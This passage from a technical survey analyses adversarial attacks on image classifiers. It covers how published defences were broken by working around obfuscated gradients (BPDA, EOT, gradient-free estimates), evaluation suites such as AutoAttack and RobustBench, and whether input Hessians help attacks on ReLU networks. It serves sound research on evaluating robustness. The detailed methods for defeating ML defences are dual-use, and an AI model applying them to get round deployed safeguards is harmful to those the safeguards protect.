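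Reparameterisation is another repair. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the purifier g leaves unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then searches over z and differentiates f(h(z)) without going through g.

Defense-GAN replaces each image with a close match from a generative network. Athalye and colleagues found images among the generator's own outputs that looked like the originals and fooled the classifier. If Defense-GAN had matched images perfectly, it would have returned these unchanged and had 0% accuracy, but its matching was imprecise and altered them enough to spoil the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of images.

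### What happened to the nine defences of 2018

Of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, Athalye and colleagues tested the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly.

| Defence | Source of the masking | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
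| Thermometer encoding | Pixels become strings of 0s and 1s | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | Non-differentiable, partly random image processing | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Units drop out at random | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random changes to the image | EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | A detector based on distances to neighbouring inputs | High-confidence examples made against the undefended network | 5% |
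| PixelDefend | A deep generative model purifies the image | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | An optimisation loop purifies the image | BPDA | 55% |

The other two defenses used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't invalidate their claims. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.031, and a network trained with a variant called cascade adversarial training kept 15% at up to 0.015.

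### Logits so large that softmax saturates

Cross-entropy can mask the gradient of a network that is differentiable, deterministic and shallow. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class k is p_k, minus 1 if k is the correct class. The input gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{k≠y} p_k ∇z_k

All the weights approach zero as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. Multiplying every logit by a constant greater than 1 makes softmax more confident, but it doesn't change the label under any allowed perturbation, so the network is exactly as vulnerable as before. The table applies this to the cat picture from the beginning, which had logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for ship, and shows the weights as 32-bit arithmetic stores them.

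| Logits multiplied by | Weight on the cat logit's gradient | Weight on the dog logit's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.29 | 0.26 |
| 10 | −0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.000000002 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

At a multiplier of 10, the gradient is tiny, but PGD uses only its sign and works as well as before. At 20, the probability of cat is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The gradient then still includes the direction that raises the dog logit, but not the one that lowers the cat logit. At 200, the probability of dog is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit float and rounds to zero. The entire gradient is then zero, so PGD can't change the input.

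The Hessian of cross-entropy with respect to the logits also vanishes when one probability is 1 and the rest are 0, because its entries are p_k(1 − p_k) on the diagonal and −p_j p_k off the diagonal.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, shrank the gradient of the loss by making the network very confident. It divided the logits by a constant such as 100 during training but not afterwards, so the logits entering the softmax became much larger. Carlini and Wagner's attack defeated it by using the margin z_y − z_k, where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z_k is the largest logit among the wrong classes. The gradient of this margin is ∇z_y − ∇z_k, which doesn't involve the softmax, so high confidence can't shrink it.

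### Networks that overfit a one-step attack

Training can also produce a network whose gradient is misleading for FGSM in particular. This happens in catastrophic overfitting, which SORA is designed to prevent. Accuracy under PGD collapses within a few epochs, while accuracy under FGSM rises and can exceed accuracy on clean images.

Teymourian and colleagues explain this by the fixed size of the training attack. If every adversarial example lies at the same distance along the gradient's sign, the network can lower its loss at that distance without lowering it anywhere nearer. They took a network trained at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of several sizes. It classified most images correctly after a step of 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply after a step of 2/255, which landed in a vulnerable region that the full 8/255 step had skipped.

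FGSM fails here because it steps beyond the short distance over which its gradient is accurate. An attacker who knew the curvature along the step could shorten the step, as SORA does, but PGD's steps are already short.

Defenders can prevent the collapse in several ways. They can start each training attack from a random point, and a later version of this method uses larger noise without clipping it to the budget. Other methods penalise the network when its gradients differ at nearby points, or adapt the step size to the training run. These methods either vary where the training attack lands or discourage the loss from curving between the image and that point.

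### Using gradient-free attacks to test for masking

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as any black-box one. If an attack that ignores gradients beats one that uses them, the gradient attack is not working properly. Athalye and colleagues list this among five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
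- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points per image, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way To Resist Adversarial Examples" reported a sign of masked gradients but did not follow it up. Adversarial examples made against a different network reduced the model's accuracy to 67%, while the paper's white-box attack left it at 80%.

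These signs show that an attack is weak, but not why. On the two cybersecurity datasets mentioned earlier, PGD was a weaker attack than FGSM only because its steps were too short. A defence can also mask its gradients without showing any of the signs, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge.

Gradient-free attacks had their clearest success against a defence designed to destroy gradients. k-Winners-Take-All replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, which makes the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin along a random direction and saw it flip between plateaus when the input changed by less than 0.1%. The gradient describes only the current plateau. Over 400 steps of PGD, the loss fluctuated wildly, and any adversarial examples the attack found seemed accidental.

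They concluded that the attacker needed the overall slope across a wider region. A standard way to estimate it uses loss values at random points on opposite sides of the image:

slope ≈ average of [L(x+δ) − L(x−δ)]·δ / (2σ²)

Here δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The result approximates the gradient of a smoothed loss, which averages over the plateaus. Tramèr and colleagues set σ to 8/255 and used 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. The attack reduced the defence's claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 13.1% to 0% with ordinary training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% with adversarial training.

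They describe the idea as a black-box attack that estimates slopes from differences between loss values, but their formula averages backpropagated gradients. The two aren't equivalent when a function has jumps. On a staircase function, every gradient is zero, and so is their average, but differences between loss values still show where the loss rises.

This attack evaluated the network two million times per image, while a typical PGD run computes 20 gradients. Gradient-free methods are a good way to check a suspicious result, but using them by default takes a lot of computation.

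### When the attacker maximises the wrong thing

An exact gradient doesn't help if the loss is a poor measure of the attack's success. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. If a loss is inconsistent, an attacker with a perfect optimiser can maximise it and still fail, and curvature information would only help the attacker reach that maximum faster.

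One defence they broke detects adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and measuring how much the logits change. Its reported detection rate was 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PGD maximises the loss, so the network misclassifies its images with unusually high confidence, and the detector picks up the drop in confidence when noise is added. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the change to the image, so its images lie close to the boundary and noise easily flips their labels, which the detector also picks up.

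An undetected adversarial example has to resemble an ordinary image in both respects. Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked an unmodified image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²

where z is the list of logits. This always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the resulting images, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. When the attackers also averaged over the noise, it caught none. Averaging over the noise with the usual loss had achieved little, so the change of objective was what made the difference.

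All 13 defences lost accuracy in the study, and most ended up no more robust than an undefended network. Nearly all their designers had tried adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence, whereas only a third of the defences reviewed in 2018 had faced one. But many had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without changing it to suit the new defence. Tramèr and colleagues used only existing techniques and concluded that the problem was methodological.

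### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein created AutoAttack to catch common evaluation failures without asking the tester to tune anything. It runs four attacks in sequence, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD on a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
- Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label.
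- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses the network's scores and no gradients.

Square Attack serves as a built-in test for masking. The DLR loss deals with saturated softmax:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin, so the loss is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. For the cat picture it is −1/3. Multiplying every logit by 200 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss and its gradient stay the same. Adding a constant to every logit also changes neither.

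Because of the denominator, an attacker can bring the DLR loss of a correctly classified image closer to zero by lowering the third-largest logit, without changing the margin. If the ship logit drops from 0 to −1, the loss rises to −1/4, although the cat logit is still 1 above the dog logit. Combining several losses gives some protection against this kind of problem.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but one case they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. The robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47% in the 2018 tests to about 44%, so AutoAttack found only a few adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

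The RobustBench leaderboard ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one fixed budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 defences, using 1,000 images for each. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the two best models kept 67.8% accuracy. On the models held out for testing, AutoAttack averaged between 192 and 6,691 forward and backward passes per image, depending on the model. Weak models need fewer passes because the first attack in AutoAttack's sequence succeeds on most images.

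Rankings at a single budget can be misleading. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. Rankings also changed with the norm, and the network that came first under ℓ∞ was in the bottom half under the other three norms they tested.

### Gradient attacks in 2026

Recent improvements have come from changing the objective and combining attacks, while still using only first derivatives. As described earlier, an image can have a high cross-entropy loss and still get the right label. To address this, Liu and colleagues designed Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), an attack that tries to maximise the difference between the probability of the most likely wrong class and that of the correct class.

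Maximising this difference directly tends to get stuck, so SDM works in stages. It first lowers the probability of the correct class. In later stages it also pushes down the second-largest probability, then the third, and so on, so that the probability they lose can go to the strongest wrong class. From the third stage on, while the label is still correct, the loss is approximately

(p_w − p_y) / (p_w − p₍ₙ₎)

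where p_w is the probability of the strongest wrong class and p₍ₙ₎ is the nth-largest probability. This resembles the DLR loss with probabilities in place of logits. Each stage starts from the result of the one before, and a run of 100 steps consists of two cycles of five stages with ten steps each.

SDM's new objective matters more than extra steps. On the MART network discussed earlier, SDM succeeded on 52.78% of images with ten steps in total, while Auto-PGD succeeded on 49.37% with ten restarts of 50 steps each. Against a different adversarially trained network, PGD failed on 190 images where the Carlini–Wagner attack had succeeded, and SDM failed on 20 of those.

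SDM alone comes close to the full AutoAttack. Across eight combinations of dataset and defence, its success rate averaged 0.25 percentage points lower, and it used 15–20% of the computation. On one large ImageNet model, AutoAttack succeeded on 70.52% of images in 112 hours, and SDM succeeded on 70.31% in about three hours. SDM's developers made these measurements themselves and chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps by trial and error. Like cross-entropy, SDM's loss uses softmax probabilities, so very large logits should make its gradient vanish too.

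Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. They ran a pool of these attacks on 17 models and recorded how quickly each one found small perturbations. A greedy algorithm then divided a fixed number of forward and backward passes among the attacks, always choosing the addition that improved the result most per pass. They tested the ensembles on 13 other models.

| Norm | Models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | Average accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
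|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

These results are for the standard budgets with 12,000 passes per image. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The largest gap was on an ImageNet model under ℓ2, where accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. AutoAttack used about 2,200 passes per image on that model, so part of the gap may come from the ensemble's extra computation. Under ℓ∞, which most researchers use, neither method has much of an advantage.

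Every attack in this pool relies on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool can't faithfully evaluate defences that mask them. Such defences still appear. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* presents an add-on classifier and warns that it obfuscates gradients and makes standard gradient attacks ineffective. The classifier assigns each image to a class through a hard choice, so small changes can make the output jump.

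The paper proposes attacking several differentiable substitutes, including the original classifier that the add-on modifies, and transferring the results. Tramèr and colleagues found that unless the substitute is nearly identical to the target, transferred attacks are often weak, and even the best typically succeed less than half the time. When an add-on shares most of its network with the original classifier, the original is a closer substitute than an independently trained copy would be, but a direct gradient-free attack would still be a useful check.

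Eight years after the first round of breaks, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no defence that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Adversarial training has survived adaptive attacks, but it lowers accuracy on clean images and gives limited protection against kinds of perturbation it wasn't trained on.

### Whether hand-made repairs count against the gradient

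This history can also be read as evidence that gradients are not enough. In case after case, the model's own gradient was insufficient, and the attack worked only after an expert had studied the code and chosen a substitute gradient, an averaged gradient or a new loss. Tramèr and colleagues themselves say that no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". If gradients were sufficient, a standard gradient attack should have broken these defences.

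The objection refutes the claim that running PGD on cross-entropy is enough to evaluate any model. It also weakens the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues as a general rule, because different first-order attacks gave completely different results on the masked defences. But the experts added knowledge of how each defence worked, which second derivatives don't contain. The Hessian of a staircase function is zero between the jumps, the Hessian of one random draw describes only that draw, and it is impossible to tell from a loss's derivatives that the loss was badly chosen.

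Some of these repairs can be automated. AutoAttack already includes a loss that doesn't flatten when logits are large and an attack that doesn't need gradients. Scionis and colleagues mention two later systems, one that tunes AutoAttack's settings to the model and another that divides iterations among attacks. Both choose among known methods, which is easier than working out that a particular layer needs a stand-in.

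The objection does expose a problem with the label "first-order". BPDA is designed to use the gradient of a function that differs from the model, and an attack on k-Winners-Take-All that relies on loss values is zero-order. So the evidence better supports the claim that attackers rarely need second derivatives than the claim that they need only the model's gradient.

The case studies show that first-order and zero-order repairs were enough to break these defences, but not whether a second-order attack would have done better on the models that survived. Masking is unlikely to explain the remaining failures against adversarially trained networks, because their gradients are informative and the losses used to attack them have been refined for years. Whether curvature could help there depends on what the Hessian of such a network contains.

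## What the Hessian of a ReLU classifier contains

For a ReLU network with cross-entropy loss, the input Hessian has an exact formula whose only derivatives are first derivatives of the logits. An attacker who computes the gradient of every logit can therefore compute the whole Hessian without differentiating twice.

### Deriving the Hessian

Inside a linear region, each logit is a linear function of the input. Let J be the matrix whose row k is the gradient of logit k, with K rows for K classes and one column for each input value. In this notation, the weighted sum of logit gradients that makes up the input gradient becomes

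g = Jᵀ(p − e_y)

where e_y has a 1 in the position of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Within the region J is constant, so only p changes with the input. The derivatives of p with respect to the logits are the entries of the logit Hessian described earlier. In matrix form this is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal. The logits change with the input at the rates in J, so the chain rule gives

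H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) derived this formula and described it as the first exact one for piecewise linear networks. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) had already used the same factors in a proof. The formula holds at every input that isn't on a kink. It covers networks built from convolutions, fully connected layers and batch normalisation, which amounts to a fixed rescaling once training ends.

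The margin loss has no curvature inside a linear region, so a second-order attack on it is identical to a first-order one.

### No downward curvature, and few curved directions

Pick a direction v and let a_k be the rate at which logit k changes along it. The formula then gives

vᵀHv = Σ p_k a_k² − (Σ p_k a_k)²

The second derivative of the loss along a direction is the variance of the logits' rates of change a_k when class k is drawn with probability p_k. A variance is never negative, so H is positive semidefinite and the loss never curves downwards inside a linear region. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) gives ½ as the largest possible eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ. The largest eigenvalue reaches ½ when two classes share all the probability equally, and the matrix shrinks to zero as the network becomes certain of one class. For given logit gradients, curvature is therefore strongest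 near a decision boundary.

The argument that attackers need the Hessian to set the step length fails for these networks. A quadratic model without downward curvature has no peak inside the budget, so the best step under it is always full length. Teymourian and colleagues' rule in SORA shortens a step only if the loss curves downwards along it. If the logits are piecewise linear, the loss has no downward curvature at either of the two points where the rule computes gradients, so any downward curvature measured comes from kinks between them.

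The sign of H is also why the Krylov-subspace attack described earlier can work despite its missing minus sign.

Yao and colleagues call the attacker's problem "saddle-free" almost everywhere, but note that the loss as a whole is still not convex. The function −|x| shows how this can happen. Its second derivative is zero on both sides of the origin, yet it has a peak at the origin, where its slope drops from 1 to −1. In a ReLU network, an isolated peak in the loss must lie on a kink, where the Hessian doesn't exist, or at the edge of the budget.

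Yao and colleagues also prove that H has rank at most K, so the loss curves in at most K independent directions. The rank is in fact at most K − 1, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, and so multiplying diag(p) − ppᵀ by a vector of ones gives p − p = 0. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the Hessian has 3,072 rows but rank at most nine.

One backward pass per logit gives J, so ten passes determine the Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image. The Hessian for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 input values would take up about 91 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, Singla and colleagues could get the Hessian's eigenvalues and eigenvectors from a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. For a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, this took about 4.2 seconds on one graphics card.

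The rank limit casts doubt on what problem the Krylov-subspace attack was solving. At its recommended settings, the attack used 65 to 117 directions for each CIFAR-10 image. On a ReLU network with exact Hessian-vector products, nine would have been enough, because g and all its products with H lie in the same nine-dimensional space. If the attacked networks used ReLU, the extra directions came from rounding errors or from finite differences taken across kinks.

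### Two classes: nothing beyond the gradient

Let w_k be the gradient of wrong logit k minus the gradient of the correct logit. Moving along w_k raises class k relative to the correct class. In these terms the two derivatives are

g = Σ p_k w_k

H = Σ p_k w_k w_kᵀ − ggᵀ

with both sums running over the wrong classes. With only two classes, each sum has a single term, and since p_wrong − p_wrong² = p_wrong·p_right,

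g = p_wrong·w

H = p_wrong·p_right·wwᵀ

Here H = (p_right/p_wrong) ggᵀ, so an attacker can compute the Hessian from the gradient and the probabilities. H has no inverse, but applying its pseudo-inverse to g gives the shortest δ with Hδ = g, and this δ is a multiple of g. The Newton direction is therefore the gradient direction, apart from its sign.

The best step is also unchanged under any norm. According to the quadratic model, a change δ raises the loss by

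p_wrong(w·δ) + ½p_wrong·p_right(w·δ)²

This depends on δ only through w·δ and is largest when w·δ is as large as the budget allows. The gradient step already maximizes w·δ under either an ℓ2 or an ℓ∞ budget.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the gradient adds up the vectors w_k, while H retains some information about the individual vectors. Suppose two wrong classes each have probability 0.2, and w is (1, 0) for one and (−1, 0) for the other, so that raising the first pixel favours one class and lowering it favours the other equally. The vectors cancel and the gradient is zero, but H has a curvature of 0.4 along the first pixel, and moving far enough in either direction produces a wrong label.

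An attacker can find the same two directions by targeting each wrong class in turn, which needs only the gradient of one logit difference at a time. DeepFool already computes these gradients when it compares the current label with every other class. These gradients give more information than H, which mixes the directions together and doesn't show which way to move along each one.

The Newton direction can be worse than the gradient when there are several classes. If the vectors w_k are linearly independent, the pseudo-inverse step with its sign reversed raises every wrong logit by the same amount relative to the correct one, however unlikely the class. The cat picture from the beginning had probabilities of 0.71 for cat, 0.26 for dog and 0.04 for ship. Suppose its three logit gradients are perpendicular and have length 1. A gradient step of length 1 narrows the gap between the cat and dog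 logits by 1.41, which is within 1% of the maximum possible. A step of the same length in the Newton direction narrows it by only 1.22, because it raises the ship logit as much as the dog logit.

Singla and colleagues identify conditions under which the Hessian adds little for many classes:

- The predicted class has a probability close to 1.
- The number of classes is large.
- All the other classes are equally unlikely.

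If each wrong class has probability ε, then to first order in ε the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ has one eigenvalue of Kε, K − 2 eigenvalues of ε, and one of zero. The large eigenvalue dominates when K is large, and its eigenvector is parallel to p − e_y, which J maps to the gradient. The Hessian is then approximately

H ≈ ggᵀ / (1 − p_y)

For 1,000 classes, the part that this approximation drops is about 3% of the size of the leading part, measured by the square root of the sum of squared eigenvalues. For ten classes it is 28%, so the result is much weaker for CIFAR-10. Both percentages are for the matrix before multiplication by J, which could stretch the dropped directions more than the leading one.

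Real classifiers rarely assign equal probability to all wrong classes. If one wrong class has nearly all the remaining probability, the two-class result applies approximately and H is again close to rank one. The Hessian adds the most information when several wrong classes are plausible. This can happen partway through an attack, as the network loses confidence in the correct class. For the altered CIFAR-10 image described earlier, the correct class had a probability of 30% and the runner-up 20%, so the other eight classes shared about half the probability.

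Singla and colleagues tested their result on saliency maps, which show how much each pixel matters to a prediction. They computed a first-order map from g and a second-order map from (2λI − H)⁻¹g, which has the same form as the best ℓ2 step for a quadratic model. For a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the two maps were nearly the same when the network was confident but differed substantially when it wasn't.

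This agreement supports the theory less than it seems to. The team set 2λ to 20 more than the largest eigenvalue of H. If the network is so confident that all the eigenvalues are far below 20, then 2λI − H is close to a multiple of the identity, and the two maps agree even if the leading eigenvector is not parallel to g. The experiment also compared maps and did not test attacks. Singla and colleagues leave open the effect of the Hessian at low confidence or with few classes, but the algebra above settles it for two classes at any confidence.

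### Kinks that the Hessian misses

The two-input network used earlier has the margin

m(x) = 1.3 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.1)

At the clean input (0.2, 0.1) the margin is 1.0, so p_wrong is 0.269 and p_right is 0.731. Only the first unit is on, which makes w equal to (1, 1). The two-class formulas then give

g = 0.269·(1, 1)

H = 0.197·(1, 1)ᵀ(1, 1)

so all four entries of H are 0.197. The table compares what these derivatives predict with the true loss at two corners of the ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. The loss at the clean input is 0.313.

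| Corner | Loss predicted from g | Loss predicted from g and H | True loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.528 | 0.591 | 0.598 | correct |
| (−0.2, 0.5) | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.798 | wrong |

The Hessian improves the prediction at (0.6, 0.5), where the attack fails. It doesn't change the prediction at the adversarial example, (−0.2, 0.5), because moving there from the clean input leaves x₁ + x₂ unchanged, and the loss near the clean input depends only on that sum. Third and higher derivatives don't change that prediction for the same reason.

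As the inputs move toward the adversarial example, the second unit switches on once each input has changed by 0.1. If both keep moving at the same rate, the margin then starts to fall four times as fast as either input moves. This change of slope is a kind of curvature over a finite distance, but it occurs entirely at the kink where the unit switches on, so the Hessian at the clean input contains none of it. Earlier, PGD found this adversarial example only from random starts beyond the kink.

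Measurements on real networks also suggest that derivatives at a single point can be a poor guide to what happens further away. Yao and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network with different batch sizes, the number of images that training uses for each weight update, and attacked it with FGSM at a budget of 0.02. These are the results on test images for two of the networks:

| Batch size | Average gradient length | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Accuracy under attack |
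|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23.6 | 234.5 | 31.2% |
| 512 | 10.4 | 100.0 | 12.9% |

The network with the smaller derivatives was much more vulnerable. Yao and colleagues suggest that its decision boundaries were less stable. Another possible explanation is that it was more confident. A more confident network has a smaller gradient and Hessian on the images it classifies correctly, even if its boundaries are equally close. Either way, small derivatives at the original image don't guarantee robustness.

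### Finding kinks by smoothing

An attacker can look for nearby kinks by averaging the network's output over small random changes to the input. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) shows that when these changes are Gaussian noise, the gradient of the averaged output equals the average of the network's gradients at the noisy inputs. This gradient therefore includes the effects of units that are off at the original input but switch on nearby.

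The same shortcut doesn't work for second derivatives. A logit's Hessian is zero almost everywhere, so averaging it over any number of nearby points still gives zero. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, average the function first and differentiate afterwards. If f is the function, δ is Gaussian noise and σ is its standard deviation, the Hessian of the blurred function is

H_σ = (1/σ²) · average of δ∇f(x+δ)ᵀ

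If the slope tends to be larger after a shift in some direction, the blurred function curves upwards in that direction. For a single ReLU unit with input u, this curvature equals the height of the noise's bell curve at u. The blurred Hessian is therefore positive on both sides of the kink and largest close to it.

In the two-input network, blurring can change which corner an attacker picks. With σ = 0.2, the gradient of the blurred margin is (−0.38, −1.34), so an ℓ∞ step still raises both inputs and ends at (0.6, 0.5), where the label is correct. With the blurred Hessian added, the predicted fall in the margin is 0.94 at that corner and 1.09 at (−0.2, 0.5), so the attacker picks the second corner, which is an adversarial example. With σ = 0.1, the predicted falls are 0.88 and 0.79, so the attacker picks (0.6, 0.5) and the attack fails. The blurred Hessian helps only if the noise is wide enough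 to reach the kink.

A quadratic model also has the same curvature in opposite directions, whereas a ReLU switches on in only one of them. With σ = 0.2, the blurred model predicts that the margin will fall by 0.32 at (0.6, −0.3), on the opposite side from the adversarial example, but the margin doesn't fall there.

Torop and colleagues tested one-step attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Each attack perturbed the image within an ℓ2 budget to lower the softmax probability of the predicted class. The table gives the percentage of images whose predicted label stayed the same, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

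| Attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 69.0 | 51.5 | 41.0 | 34.0 | 21.5 |
| Gradient and Hessian | 68.0 | 51.5 | 40.5 | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| Smoothed gradient | 65.0 | 42.0 | 27.5 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| Smoothed gradient and Hessian | 62.5 | 38.5 | 26.5 | 15.0 | 4.5 |

Adding the ordinary Hessian made almost no difference. Its largest gain was three of the 200 test images, or 1.5 percentage points. Smoothing the gradient had a much larger effect, reducing the figure at ε = 0.4 from 34% to 17%. Adding the smoothed Hessian improved results by a further 1 to 3.5 points at the four smaller budgets but made them worse at the largest.

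The pattern was similar on MNIST and on FMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, with 400 images each. The smoothed Hessian did better than the smoothed gradient in 12 of the 15 combinations of dataset and budget, tied in two and did worse in one. The advantage was fairly consistent, but the largest gain was still 3.5 points.

The Hessian had a larger effect when Torop and colleagues also replaced every ReLU with SoftPlus, a function that rounds off the kink, and computed derivatives of the modified network. At ε = 0.4 on CIFAR-10, adding this network's Hessian to its gradient lowered the figure from 29.5% to 23.5%. The smoothed gradient without the Hessian still did better, at 17%.

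The smoothed Hessian helped predict the network's output much more than it helped attack the network. At random points within 0.25 of a CIFAR-10 image, adding it to the smoothed gradient cut the mean squared error in the predicted logit from 0.013 to 0.00098. But an attacker needs accurate predictions at the worst point within the allowed distance, and random points are rarely similar to it.

Torop and colleagues suggest that the smoothed Hessian did worse at ε = 1.0 because the network is too complex over that distance for a quadratic model to approximate well. Their method for solving the quadratic problem may also have contributed. It restricts the attack to the span of the leading eigenvectors of H, keeping enough of them to cover 80% of the total eigenvalue magnitude on CIFAR-10, and so discards any part of the gradient outside that span.

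These experiments didn't include PGD, which can respond to kinks by crossing them and recomputing the gradient, so they don't show whether smoothing finds adversarial examples that an iterative attack misses. The smoothed Hessian also comes entirely from gradients at nearby points, so an attacker can get any advantage it has without computing a second derivative.

### Smooth activations and attention

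Many newer networks use activation functions without kinks, such as GELU and SiLU (another name for Swish). Their logits are no longer piecewise linear, so the Hessian gains a second term:

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σ (p_k − [k = y])·∇²z_k

The bracket is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ∇²z_k is the Hessian of logit k. The first part, the Gauss–Newton matrix, usually approximates the Hessian, but *Beyond Folklore* (2019) notes that it is exact for ReLU classifiers. The second part can have negative curvature, and the number of classes doesn't limit its rank. With smooth activations, the margin loss has a nonzero Hessian too.

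GELU multiplies a unit's input u by the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. If φ is the standard normal density, its second derivative is

φ(u)·(2 − u²)

*Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) calculates that GELU's second derivative lies between about −0.11 and 0.80. It is largest at u = 0 and negative when |u| exceeds about 1.4. GELU's slope goes from near 0 for very negative inputs to near 1 for very positive ones, the same total change that a ReLU's slope makes at its kink. GELU spreads this change over a range of inputs, so the Hessian at one point can include part of it.

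The width of an activation function's bend determines how much of its curvature a Hessian can include. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) studies a version of GELU with an adjustable parameter β, whose second derivative is large only when the input u is within about 1/β of zero. As β grows, the function approaches ReLU and this range narrows. A wide bend also lets a unit contribute to the gradient where a ReLU unit would be off. At u = −0.2, for example, GELU has a slope of 0.34, while ReLU has a slope of zero.

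There is little evidence on how large the second term is for pixels. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) measured the gap between the full Hessian and its Gauss–Newton part in a small six-layer network. After training, the gap was larger with smooth activations than with piecewise linear ones. It was 0.27 for SoftPlus, 0.36 for SiLU and 0.52 for GELU, which is also their order by average squared second derivative. These values may not carry over to pixels, because the paper studies curvature between layers and warns that contributions from different units can cancel.

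Singla and colleagues also used the input Hessian of a network that isn't piecewise linear. They repeated their saliency-map comparison on SE-ResNet-50, which includes sigmoid functions. The two maps again agreed at high confidence and could differ at low confidence, but their choice of λ limits what this shows, as it did for the ReLU network.

Transformers add curvature even if all their activations are ReLUs, because attention uses softmax and multiplies quantities that both depend on the image. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) examined second derivatives with respect to the weights of a small vision transformer on MNIST, and found the greatest curvature in the weights that produce attention's "values", the vectors that attention averages. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much attention contributes to the input Hessian. The finding that second derivatives add almost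 nothing to logit gradients is therefore secure for ReLU classifiers but untested for vision transformers.

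## Cost and measured results, and why the literature stayed with gradients

A gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so PGD with 20 steps takes 40 passes. Scionis and colleagues measure an attack's compute as its total number of forward and backward passes, which allows a fair comparison between attacks whose steps use different numbers of passes.

### What second derivatives cost

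A Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as a gradient. Qian and colleagues count one forward and one backward pass for the differencing method, beyond those already used to compute the gradient. Double backpropagation also adds roughly two passes, because it runs backwards through both passes of the gradient calculation, and it needs extra memory to store the record of that calculation.

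The full Hessian has one column for every input value, so an attacker using differencing needs one gradient at the image and another for each column. For a ReLU classifier, one forward pass and one backward pass per logit are enough. The table gives the number of passes for one image.

| Derivative | CIFAR-10 (3,072 values, 10 classes) | ImageNet (150,528 values, 1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
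| One Hessian-vector product, if the gradient is known | 2 | 2 |
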